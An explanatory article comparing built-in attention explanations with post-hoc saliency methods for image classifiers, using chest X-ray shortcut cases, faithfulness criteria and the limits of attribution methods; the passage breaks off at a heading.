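# Classifiers with built-in explanations and attention losses, compared with post-hoc explanation methods

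## What separates a built-in explanation from a post-hoc one?

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a medical scan, to one or more categories. Most image classifiers today are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a prediction directly from those numbers. Researchers who want a reason usually train an ordinary classifier, then produce a post-hoc explanation by running a separate procedure that estimates which parts of the input mattered. Other researchers design the classifier so that the quantities it computes to make a prediction also serve as a built-in explanation. In image classifiers, this explanation is often an attention map, the set of weights with which the model combines the parts of the image. Some designers also add a term to the training objective that rewards attention maps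 with a chosen property.

Advocates of built-in explanations expect them to be more reliable than post-hoc ones because they come from the model's own computation. "Reliable" can mean that an explanation map looks right to a person, that it describes the model correctly, or that the model relies on the right evidence, and none of these guarantees the others.

### One X-ray classifier, explained in both ways

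In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a typical medical classifier on chest X-rays of 320 by 320 pixels. The classifier, DenseNet-121, passes small filters over an image in many successive layers. The last of these layers outputs a 10 by 10 grid with 1,024 numbers, called features, at each location. The model averages each feature over the 100 locations, and a final linear layer turns the 1,024 averages into 14 scores, one for each finding, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart.

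Training adjusts the network to lower a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the correct labels. Chapagai and colleagues used a cross-entropy loss, which penalises the model for giving a low probability to a finding that is present or a high probability to one that is absent. This loss does not depend on where in the image the evidence lies.

To explain a prediction afterwards, they computed an attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed. An attribution for an image, shown as a heatmap, is called a saliency map. One of their methods, Grad-CAM, calculates how much the pneumonia score would change if each of the 1,024 features rose slightly, and uses these sensitivities as weights. At each grid location, it adds up the weighted features and sets negative totals to zero. It then stretches the resulting 10 by 10 map over the X-ray. Grad-CAM does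 all this without changing the classifier.

Now suppose that the designers replace the plain average with attention. For each location u the model computes a weight aᵤ. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the model takes the weighted average of the features. If Aᵤ stands for the features at location u, and w and b for the final layer's weights and constant for pneumonia, then

score = b + Σᵤ aᵤ (w · Aᵤ)

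The attention map is a heatmap of the weights aᵤ. Changing these weights generally changes the score, whereas changing the Grad-CAM map does not. But the attention map alone doesn't show how much each location contributes to the score. In the formula, location u adds aᵤ (w · Aᵤ) to the pneumonia score, so a location with a large weight may add nothing or may lower the score. All 14 findings also share the same map unless the designers give each finding its own.

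The original classifier is a borderline case. With a plain average, every aᵤ equals 1/100, and the contributions of the 100 locations still add up exactly to the score minus the constant. Chapagai and colleagues stress that, before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the map is a spatial rearrangement of the class score. The map is post-hoc because it requires no change to the model, yet it consists of quantities that the model uses. The heatmap a doctor sees lacks the negative part, so it no longer adds up to the score. The identity also depends on the final averaging step, so it does not hold for the second model in their study, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches that exchange information and has no such step.

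### Faithfulness, plausibility and the hospital marker

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model's prediction depends on. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what people consider the right evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for language models and complained that many authors blur it. (Some papers write "fidelity" for faithfulness.)

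A well-known case from radiology shows how built-in and post-hoc explanations differ. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so anything in the image that reveals the hospital also predicts pneumonia. Such a cue is called a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the intended task. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the image, reached an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the chance that a random X-ray with pneumonia ranks above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

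The hospital is also easy to identify from an X-ray. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH. Heatmaps showed that it had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. To test whether pneumonia classifiers use such cues, the team built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was distributed between the two hospitals. When 5% of the X-rays from each hospital showed pneumonia, the classifier scored 0.739 on new X-rays from the same hospitals and 0.732 on those from the third system, in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana. This is good evidence that the classifier used the hospital to predict pneumonia, but not that it used the token in particular,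 since most regions of an X-ray were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

If a pneumonia classifier relies on the token, a map that highlights the token is faithful, because it describes the model correctly, but implausible, because any radiologist would object to it. A map that highlights the lungs would look plausible but be unfaithful, since it wouldn't show what the model relies on. In the extreme case, a program could produce plausible maps by outlining the lungs on every X-ray without using the classifier.

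In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found explanations that were faithful but implausible. Saliency maps for their COVID-19 classifiers often highlighted laterality markers, the signs that tell left from right on an X-ray. To test the maps, they swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 shifted toward the label of the image each marker came from, by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. This experiment established that the maps were right about the markers, which looking at the maps alone could not have done.

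Whether a classifier relies on the right evidence depends on the model, not the map, and a model that relies on the right evidence can still make a wrong prediction. Chapagai and colleagues found that DenseNet-121's saliency maps concentrated on the chest about equally for correct findings and false alarms. They attribute this to confident false alarms being based on strong apparent evidence for the finding, which is located in the chest just as real disease is.

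In practice, people often check plausibility when they need faithfulness. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a small survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. 44.1% had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that usefulness doesn't establish faithfulness either. They imagine a text classifier whose heatmaps mark random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these heatmaps, because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, but they would learn nothing true about how the model works.

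### Five conditions for an inherently interpretable model

Advocates of built-in explanations need to state what these explanations guarantee if they are to be more than heatmaps from a different part of the network. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines inherent interpretability specifically enough to check. The authors belong to Guide Labs, which builds such models commercially, so they have an interest in how people define the term. They wrote the definition for language models, including their own Steerling-8B, but it also applies to classifiers.

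The definition is relative to a kind of attribution and to a set of interventions, meaning changes that someone might make to the input or to the model's internal quantities. A model is inherently interpretable in this sense if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions. Restated for the X-ray classifier, they are:

- Nativeness: the quantities in the explanation belong to the computation that produces the score. The attention weights aᵤ meet this condition.
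- Agreement: the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. If the map credits the lower left lung with 1.2 points of the pneumonia score, then hiding that region should lower the score by about 1.2. The gap between the predicted and the observed change must stay within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for the intervention. A classifier that has never met an X-ray with a grey rectangle on it may react to the rectangle, and the change in its score then reveals little about the lung underneath.
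- Interpretation: the description that people attach to each quantity is accurate. An internal variable labelled "fluid in the lungs" fails if it also encodes the hospital.
- Coverage: the quantities in the explanation account for at least a stated share of the score, and the explanation reports the remainder openly.

Madsen and colleagues group nativeness, agreement and validity under causal faithfulness, and interpretation and coverage under semantic faithfulness. They define a faithful attribution in general as one that satisfies agreement and validity. A post-hoc method may happen to satisfy both for a particular model, but ordinary training does not guarantee it.

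The attention classifier above meets the criteria on this list less well than its name suggests. It has nativeness by design. It lacks agreement if the explanation is the bare weights, because aᵤ is not the contribution of location u. The products aᵤ (w · Aᵤ) do better because they add up to the score, but this holds only for interventions on the last layer. Hiding part of the X-ray itself also changes the attention weights and the features at other locations. Interpretation is doubtful for a related reason. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) explains that the deep features at one location have already absorbed information from much or all of the image. A bright cell over the lung may therefore represent features that include information from the token in the corner.

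Madsen and colleagues describe the definition as a targeted guarantee, meaning that it covers chosen questions about a model, such as which inputs mattered, and does not require that anyone understand every neuron. It also does not require the model to rely on the right evidence. A classifier that diagnosed pneumonia from the metal token, and accurately attributed its score to the token, could meet all five conditions and still be a bad classifier, although its fault would be easy to find.

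### The dispute over post-hoc explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the best-known case against post-hoc methods, Rudin (2018) argues that an explanation of an opaque model cannot be fully faithful. If it were, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user does not know which ones. She adds that saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look essentially alike.

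Rudin also rejects the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, but a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. She suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law might forbid opaque models when an interpretable one performs equally well.

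That evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful variables. For images, Rudin claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Her argument about completeness also applies to attention maps, which summarise a small part of a large network. A deep classifier with an attention map is very different from a three-rule list, and only some of the arguments for such lists apply to it.

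Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023) take a position closer to attention-based classifiers in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, a viewpoint published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025. They expect large neural networks to stay dominant, so they want to design interpretable networks rather than explain opaque ones afterwards or go back to simple models. They think explanations should be quick, accurate, actionable, understandable and consistent, and they fault post-hoc methods on most of these counts. One of their proposals, InterpretCC, has a gate that selects features or groups of features for each input and passes only those to the rest of the network. They claim complete certainty for the resulting explanation, but that certainty covers only which features the rest of the network received, not how it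 used them.

The case for post-hoc methods is largely practical. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, note that these methods work on existing models, often of any type, and cannot harm accuracy because they don't change the model. A court that must establish why a deployed system failed needs an explanation of that system, not of a better-designed replacement. Interpretable designs tend to be specific to a task, and companies seldom build them. The 2026 paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin herself, still prefers interpretable models when feasible but grants that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for many large modern models. The X-ray cases also support post-hoc methods, since both Zech's and DeGrave's teams found the markers using heatmaps of finished networks.

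Jacovi and Goldberg object to how the two sides divide the field. They write that a model's inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted". Their example is attention, which researchers had treated as interpretable by nature until several studies cast doubt on its faithfulness. They want built-in and post-hoc explanations to face the same tests. These tests should not use human judgements of quality or correct labels, because both measure what the model should do rather than what it does. Since they expect no method to pass in every case, they also want faithfulness measured by degree, for particular models, tasks or inputs, rather than judged as faithful or unfaithful. Their position seems the soundest. It also fits the five conditions, of which only nativeness follows from placing the explanation inside the model.

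### Three designs

Papers in this field use terms inconsistently. Some call a Grad-CAM heatmap "attention", and Swamy and colleagues put Grad-CAM in a separate category, "in-hoc". The role the map plays in the prediction distinguishes three designs.

In the simplest, the designers train a standard model on the classification loss alone and compute a map afterwards, as with the DenseNet-121 above.

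Another design keeps the standard model but regularises its post-hoc map during training. This is the classical form of explanation-guided learning, which Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, write as a sum:

total loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

At each training step, a differentiable method, such as Grad-CAM or the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, produces a map. The explanation loss compares this map with a rationale, the region a person marked as the evidence, and the loss weight λ sets how much the comparison counts. The map affects training, but the finished classifier does not use it to make predictions. Training could therefore move the map onto the lungs while the score still depends on the token. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that a model may learn to give plausible explanations while relying on shortcuts.

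Only the remaining design has a built-in explanation, because the model makes its decision through its own attention. The classifier of Aniraj and colleagues uses two networks, a selector and a predictor. The selector processes the whole image and marks each patch as in or out. The predictor receives only the patches marked in, so the content of the others can affect the answer only through the selector's choice. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) instead describes a transformer whose prediction is a sum of contributions from the individual patches.

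An explanation trained together with the model is not necessarily built-in. The classifier in *Interpretability-Aware Vision Transformer* (2023) has a predictor and an interpreter, which are trained together. The interpreter learns to simulate the predictor and supplies the attention map. The answer comes from the predictor, so the map describes a good imitation of the decision rather than the decision itself.

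Designers can also add a second loss term when the classifier uses attention to make its decision. The total loss has the same form as in explanation-guided learning, with an auxiliary attention loss in place of the explanation loss. But the attention loss shapes weights that the classifier uses, so a change in the attention map also changes what reaches the final layer.

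## How do post-hoc methods explain a standard classifier, and where do they fail?

Post-hoc methods start from a trained classifier, such as a DenseNet-121 that turns an X-ray x into a pneumonia score S(x). Some differentiate the score with respect to the pixels or to features deeper in the network. Others change the X-ray and run the classifier again.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest attribution for pixel i is the gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes when that pixel becomes slightly brighter. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes this gradient for all pixels in one backward pass from the output to the input. Gradient maps tend to look noisy, and researchers have developed variants that look better. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several copies of the image, each with random noise added. Guided Backprop changes the backward pass by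 also discarding negative gradients at every ReLU, a unit that replaces negative values with zero.

A gradient describes only a very small change. Once the evidence for a finding is strong, a classifier's score often levels off, and the gradient there is close to zero even though the evidence produced the score. This is called saturation. Integrated gradients deals with it by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image x̄, usually all black, to the actual image:

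IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions of all pixels then add up to S(x) − S(x̄), a property known as completeness. The choice of baseline matters because a pixel that equals its baseline value always gets zero attribution. With a black baseline, the black parts of an X-ray therefore get none, even though air outside a collapsed lung shows up as a dark area.

### Grad-CAM

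Two formulas make the Grad-CAM procedure exact. Let Aᵤₖ be the value of feature k at location u, and Z the number of locations (100 in the DenseNet example). Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the score over all locations, which gives one weight per feature:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵤ ∂S/∂Aᵤₖ

These weights give the map:

map at u = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵤₖ)

In the DenseNet, the score depends on each feature only through its average, so the gradient is wₖ/Z at every location, where wₖ is the final layer's weight for feature k. Averaging these identical gradients loses no information, which is why the DenseNet's map is a rearrangement of its score. In a network with more complicated layers after the grid, the gradient differs between locations, and averaging discards those differences. The map is also coarse, since each cell of a 10 by 10 map covers 32 by 32 pixels of the X-ray. Guided Grad-CAM is meant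 to recover the detail by multiplying the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backprop map.

### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Perturbation methods need no access to the inside of the model. Occlusion hides one region i, for instance behind a grey square, and records how far the score falls:

occlusionᵢ = S(x) − S(x with region i hidden)

LIME hides many combinations of image regions and records the classifier's score for each. The regions are usually superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME then fits a linear model to the recorded scores and uses the model's coefficients as the attributions. The linear model is a surrogate, meaning a simple model that approximates the classifier near this one image.

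SHAP also considers combinations, but it weights them by a rule from game theory, the Shapley value. Let v(J) be the average score when the features in group J keep their actual values and the others take values drawn from the data. With d features, the attribution of feature i is

Φᵢ = Σ over groups J without i of [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J and i) − v(J) ]

The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of J come before i. The second is what feature i adds to group J. SHAP therefore gives a feature's average contribution over all orderings. Like integrated gradients, it satisfies completeness. Even 20 regions give 524,288 groups for each region, so practical versions such as KernelSHAP estimate the sum from a sample of groups.

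### One X-ray, four different attributions

Suppose that a classifier's pneumonia score rises with the total cloudiness of the two lungs and stops rising at 1:

S = min(1, left + right)

A patient has 2 units of cloudiness in the left lung and 0.5 in the right, so the score is 1. If clear lungs serve as the baseline and as the replacement for hidden regions, the methods give these attributions:

| Method | Left lung | Right lung | Sum |
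|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| SHAP | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

A slight change in either lung leaves the total above 1, so both gradients are zero. Hiding the left lung lowers the total to 0.5 and halves the score, while hiding the right lung lowers the total to 2 and leaves the score unchanged. SHAP averages what each lung adds over the two possible orders. The left lung adds 1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, an average of 0.75, while the right lung adds 0.5 or 0, an average of 0.25. Integrated gradients follows the path from clear lungs to this patient, and the total reaches 1 at 40% of the way. The gradient of the score with respect to the total is 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so the method assigns 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to the left lung and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the right.

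These numbers are all calculated correctly. The gradient shows that a small change would make no difference, and occlusion shows that the patient would score 1 without the right lung's cloudiness. But a doctor who read the gradient map as a list of what produced the diagnosis would wrongly conclude that neither lung mattered.

### How often the methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how explanation methods disagree on real models. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They then compared six methods (gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP), but did not include Grad-CAM.

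For a network that sorts news sentences by topic, most pairs of explanation methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of their 11 highest-ranked words, where 11 words is about a quarter of an average sentence. A network that predicted COMPAS risk categories had only seven input features, but 10 of the 15 pairs of methods still ranked them in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for several defendants. Disagreement tended to be worse for neural networks than for logistic regression, and worse with more features.

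On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored superpixels, agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Some of that gap probably comes from ranking pixels instead of superpixels, since noise that a person wouldn't notice in the heatmap can easily change the exact order of thousands of neighbouring pixels.

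In another study, about two dozen researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations for the COMPAS network. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

This is strong evidence that users cannot treat one method's output as *the* explanation, but it does not show which method is wrong, or whether any of them is. Agreement would not show that the methods are accurate either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) made agreement among explanation methods a training objective, so developers can set how much the methods disagree. If two maps match because the model was trained to make them match, their agreement is not independent evidence of accuracy.

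### What the impossibility theorems assume

In the example, integrated gradients gives the left lung 0.8, although making that lung slightly clearer or cloudier would not change the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. They consider a user who has the attributions for an input x and wants to know how the model would respond if one feature changed within some distance of its current value, for example whether the score would go up or down, or whether it would change at all.

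The theorems cover attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients and SHAP both do. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

Suppose a model has a single feature, and its score is 0 at the baseline and 1 at x. Completeness forces the attribution to be 1, whether the score is rising, falling or flat at x. Linearity extends this ambiguity to models with many features. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that no rule for interpreting these attributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing, because every rule fails on some models. A positive attribution does not imply that raising the feature raises the score, and an attribution of zero does not imply that the feature is irrelevant. Yet one clinical-trial study they cite took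 Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of the treatment.

The result needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around x, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about. A black baseline image normally satisfies this.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near x with suitable behaviour further away. Networks built from ReLUs satisfy this at a reasonable size. Linear models don't, and for them most attribution methods give correct answers.

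The theorems rule out only a worst-case guarantee, so a particular X-ray classifier may be much better behaved than the models in the proof. But Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on eight standard datasets of tables and images and found that they can fail on average too. The theorems do not apply to the plain gradient, which is correct for infinitesimally small changes, or to Grad-CAM and occlusion, which lack completeness. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question, then varying the feature and querying the model many times.

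*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a single explanation rules anything out. The analysis starts with all the functions that a user considers possible and keeps those that give the observed prediction at x. It then keeps only those that also give the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step narrows down the predictions that the model could make on a random sample of other inputs.

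For the class of all differentiable functions, the gradient at x is uninformative, even if the user knows an upper limit on how steep the function can be, because a tiny wiggle around x can produce any permitted gradient without changing the prediction for any other point in the sample. If the user also knows a limit on how fast the gradient can change, the wiggle is impossible and the gradient becomes informative. SHAP is similarly uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but informative for trees whose depth has a known limit. Where either method is uninformative, explaining more inputs does not help, as long as their number is finite.

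These theorems concern tables of data, not images, and most of them assume that the data can fall anywhere in the input space. They also set a strict standard, under which a function is ruled out only if it is impossible, not merely improbable. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still help with debugging or exploring data, but they object to relying on them in court or in a hospital. They attribute the problem to trying to describe an arbitrarily complex function from one point, not to badly designed algorithms. If they are right, a built-in attention map does not avoid this problem just because the model computes it, since the map also describes the model's behaviour on one image.

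### The randomisation tests and their critics

The theorems assume that an explanation depends on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that some popular saliency maps hardly do. They took Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output layer down to the input. At each stage, they compared the saliency maps with the originals. They ran the same test on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

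The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. The Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was randomized. Integrated gradients and gradient times input fell in between. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomization, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradient is meaningless.

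In a second test, the team shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks had learned nothing about what digits look like and did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. Adebayo and colleagues also compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which traces sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier, and found them strikingly similar.

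The paper's main lesson, that a convincing picture proves very little, has held up better than its verdict on individual methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A correct map highlights the digit, and a random network's map may well do so too, so the similarity could come from the task rather than the method. They built tasks in which the right answer was known. In one, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the photograph that mattered, and its maps for the trained network looked different from those for a random one. The evidence is mainly example images, so it shows that Guided Backprop can depend on the model, but not that it does so reliably.

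*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) identifies two faults in the randomisation test. The first is that a method that produces only noise gets an excellent score, because a common measure of similarity between maps depends on how far they vary together, and two maps of pure noise do not. The second is that a network with random upper layers keeps part of its old behaviour. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, no upper layers can respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, where shortcut connections carry signals past each layer, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the originals after the team randomised a single layer.

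Binder and colleagues also replaced the highest-rated patches of 1,000 ImageNet pictures with blurred copies. By this measure, Guided Backprop and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network layer by layer, clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients. The randomisation test had ranked them the other way round. Several members of the team had invented LRP, and the team concedes that such tests have the drawback of using unnatural images. But their main conclusion, which does not depend on this comparison, is that randomisation can show whether a map responds to the model's weights at all but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

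Researchers still use the test, including on built-in explanations. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* reports that its transformer's maps changed greatly when the weights were random, and presents this as a sign that the maps highlight the regions the model uses. The result supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Many people compute saliency maps hoping to catch shortcuts, and the hospital tokens and laterality markers show that this can work. Those cues were compact, visible objects in places where no sign of lung disease could appear. Shortcuts are harder to find when the user does not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues addressed this case in 2022 and stated their conclusion in their paper's title, *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*.

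The X-ray cases suggest why. A heatmap only marks locations, so it can expose a token in the corner of an image but not a cue without a location, such as the overall contrast of one hospital's images. Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an X-ray can reveal which hospital it came from, so a bright patch over the lungs could come from a classifier that has learned to recognise pneumonia or from one that has learned to recognise images from Mount Sinai. Changing the suspected cue and running the model again, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers, can distinguish the two, but someone has to suspect the cue first, and a saliency map can at best suggest which cues to test.

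Comparing the map with a radiologist's markings does not solve this problem. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, observe that such a comparison can confirm an explanation only if we assume that the model already tracks the real phenomenon. That assumption is false when the model relies on a shortcut. If the map misses the region the radiologist marked, either the map or the model may be wrong.

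Oh and Jin's main argument concerns scientists who use explanations to learn about the world. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model describes how the model reaches its predictions, which may differ from how the outcomes arise in nature. They accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, provided outside theory or experiments support them. The argument applies equally to built-in explanations, because it does not depend on where the explanation comes from.

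### Faults of the method and faults of the setting

Some of these failures are specific to particular methods, not to post-hoc explanation in general, so a user can avoid them by choosing another method. Guided Backprop tends to trace edges because of how it treats negative gradients. Integrated gradients assigns zero attribution to any pixel that matches the baseline, and Grad-CAM discards the evidence against a finding.

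Other failures arise because ordinary training prepares the model only to predict. Madsen and colleagues, whose senior author is Adebayo, also an author of the randomisation tests, argue this for each method. A gradient predicts the effect of removing a region only if the model is nearly linear over a change of that size. Standard training does not encourage this, and a user given a finished model may have no way to check it. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP measure larger changes directly, but they may fail the validity condition because ordinary training does not prepare the model for altered inputs. Switching between gradients and these methods therefore replaces one problem with the other.

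Training can reduce the second problem without giving the model an attention map. If the classifier is regularly trained on images with hidden regions, such images become ordinary inputs, and occlusion measures something closer to what its users want. Madsen and colleagues count such a model as inherently interpretable with respect to its inputs. The explanation still comes from an occlusion test on the finished model, so the advantage comes from the training.

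Another objection is that two models with the same accuracy can produce contradictory attributions for the same input. This matters to anyone who wants to learn about pneumonia from an attribution map. It is less clearly a fault of the explanation, since the two models may rely on different evidence, in which case faithful maps should differ.

A dishonest provider can also manipulate many post-hoc explanations to mislead the people who rely on them, as Günther and colleagues note earlier research has established.

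## How can attention be made part of a classifier's decision?

A classifier can supply its own attributions if it computes each class score as a sum in which every term belongs to one part of the image. Attention makes such a sum easy to build. *SAP-ViT* (Zhang, Nejdl and Tang, 2026) uses attention this way to classify medical images, and its core design includes little beyond what this requires.

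### From attention weights to contributions

A vision transformer computes a list of features for each patch of the image. It usually classifies from one extra list, the class token. This token combines information from all the patches, so the score can't be divided directly among them. SAP-ViT makes its final decision from the patch features instead. Let Aᵤ be the features of patch u after the last layer. A small network turns each Aᵤ into a single number rᵤ, and the softmax function turns these numbers into attention weights, aᵤ = exp(rᵤ) / Σᵥ exp(rᵥ).

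From here on, the model works like the X-ray classifier with attention: it passes the weighted average of the features to a linear layer, which has weights wⱼ and a constant bⱼ for each class j. Because this layer is linear, it makes no difference whether the model applies it to the average or to each patch before averaging:

Sⱼ = bⱼ + Σᵤ aᵤ (wⱼ · Aᵤ)

The value of patch u for class j is wⱼ · Aᵤ, and the patch's contribution is its attention weight times this value. The contributions of all patches plus the constant bⱼ equal the class score exactly, and computing them requires no gradients, baselines or sampling. All classes share the same attention weights but have different values, so each class gets its own map of contributions.

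Suppose that an image has three patches and the constant is zero:

| Patch | Attention weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 |

The score is 0.56. The patches' contributions explain it better than an attention heatmap would. The heatmap would be brightest at patch 1, which supplies about a tenth of the score. Patch 2 gets half as much attention but decides the outcome. Patch 3 lowers the score, which a heatmap of positive weights cannot show.

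Even so, the contributions do not always predict how the score changes when a patch is removed. Setting the weight of patch 1 to zero and leaving the other weights alone lowers the score by exactly 0.06. But if patch 1 is removed before the softmax, the other two weights grow to 0.75 and 0.25 so that they still add up to 1, and the score rises to 1.25. It rises because the score is a weighted average of the values, and patch 1 has a below-average value. The contributions therefore satisfy agreement, one of Madsen and colleagues' five conditions, for the first intervention but not for the second, although the two sound almost the same.

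### Why pathologists' heatmaps needed a different last layer

Attention became common early in pathology, where a digitised slide can contain thousands of patches but has only one label. The standard model takes a weighted sum of the patch features and passes it through a non-linear network ψ, so its score cannot be split exactly into contributions from each patch. *Additive MIL* (Javed, Juyal and colleagues, 2022) lists problems with reading such a model's attention weights as evidence. The weights do not show whether a patch counts for or against a given class, as in the three-patch example. ψ can also turn a small weight into a large effect, or make two moderately weighted tumour patches decisive only in combination.

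Their remedy changes the order of two operations:

standard: score = ψ(Σᵤ aᵤ Aᵤ)
additive: score = Σᵤ ψ(aᵤ Aᵤ)

The network can stay non-linear because the model adds up the results afterwards. On three sets of cancer slides, the additive version classified about as well as the standard one, or better.

Javed and colleagues also prove that a patch's contribution is proportional to its Shapley value. This follows if the attention weights stay fixed, since each patch then adds the same amount regardless of which others are present. It no longer holds if the softmax redistributes the weights for every group of patches. In the three-patch example, with a score of 0 for an empty image, patch 1 would then have a Shapley value of −0.25 rather than 0.06.

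Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, measured how poorly raw attention weights identify the evidence for a prediction. Across nine pathology datasets and nine model designs, keeping only the patches with the most attention lowered Macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts every class equally, by an average of 0.078. Removing those patches changed it by only 0.033. Removal had a small effect partly because the slides contain redundant evidence. In a set of breast tissue slides, 73% had at least two separate groups of patches that could each preserve the prediction alone, which a single ranking by attention does not reveal.

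Li and Su therefore train the selection of patches directly. They add a gate between 0 and 1 for each patch, penalise the model when the average gate exceeds 5%, and tie the gates to written descriptions of tissue such as "necrotic tumor cells". Macro-F1 was 0.722 with only the selected patches, compared with 0.640 with the patches that ordinary attention ranked highest. These experiments are evidence against using attention weights as explanations, but they did not test exact contributions like those of Javed and colleagues.

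### The Concept Transformer

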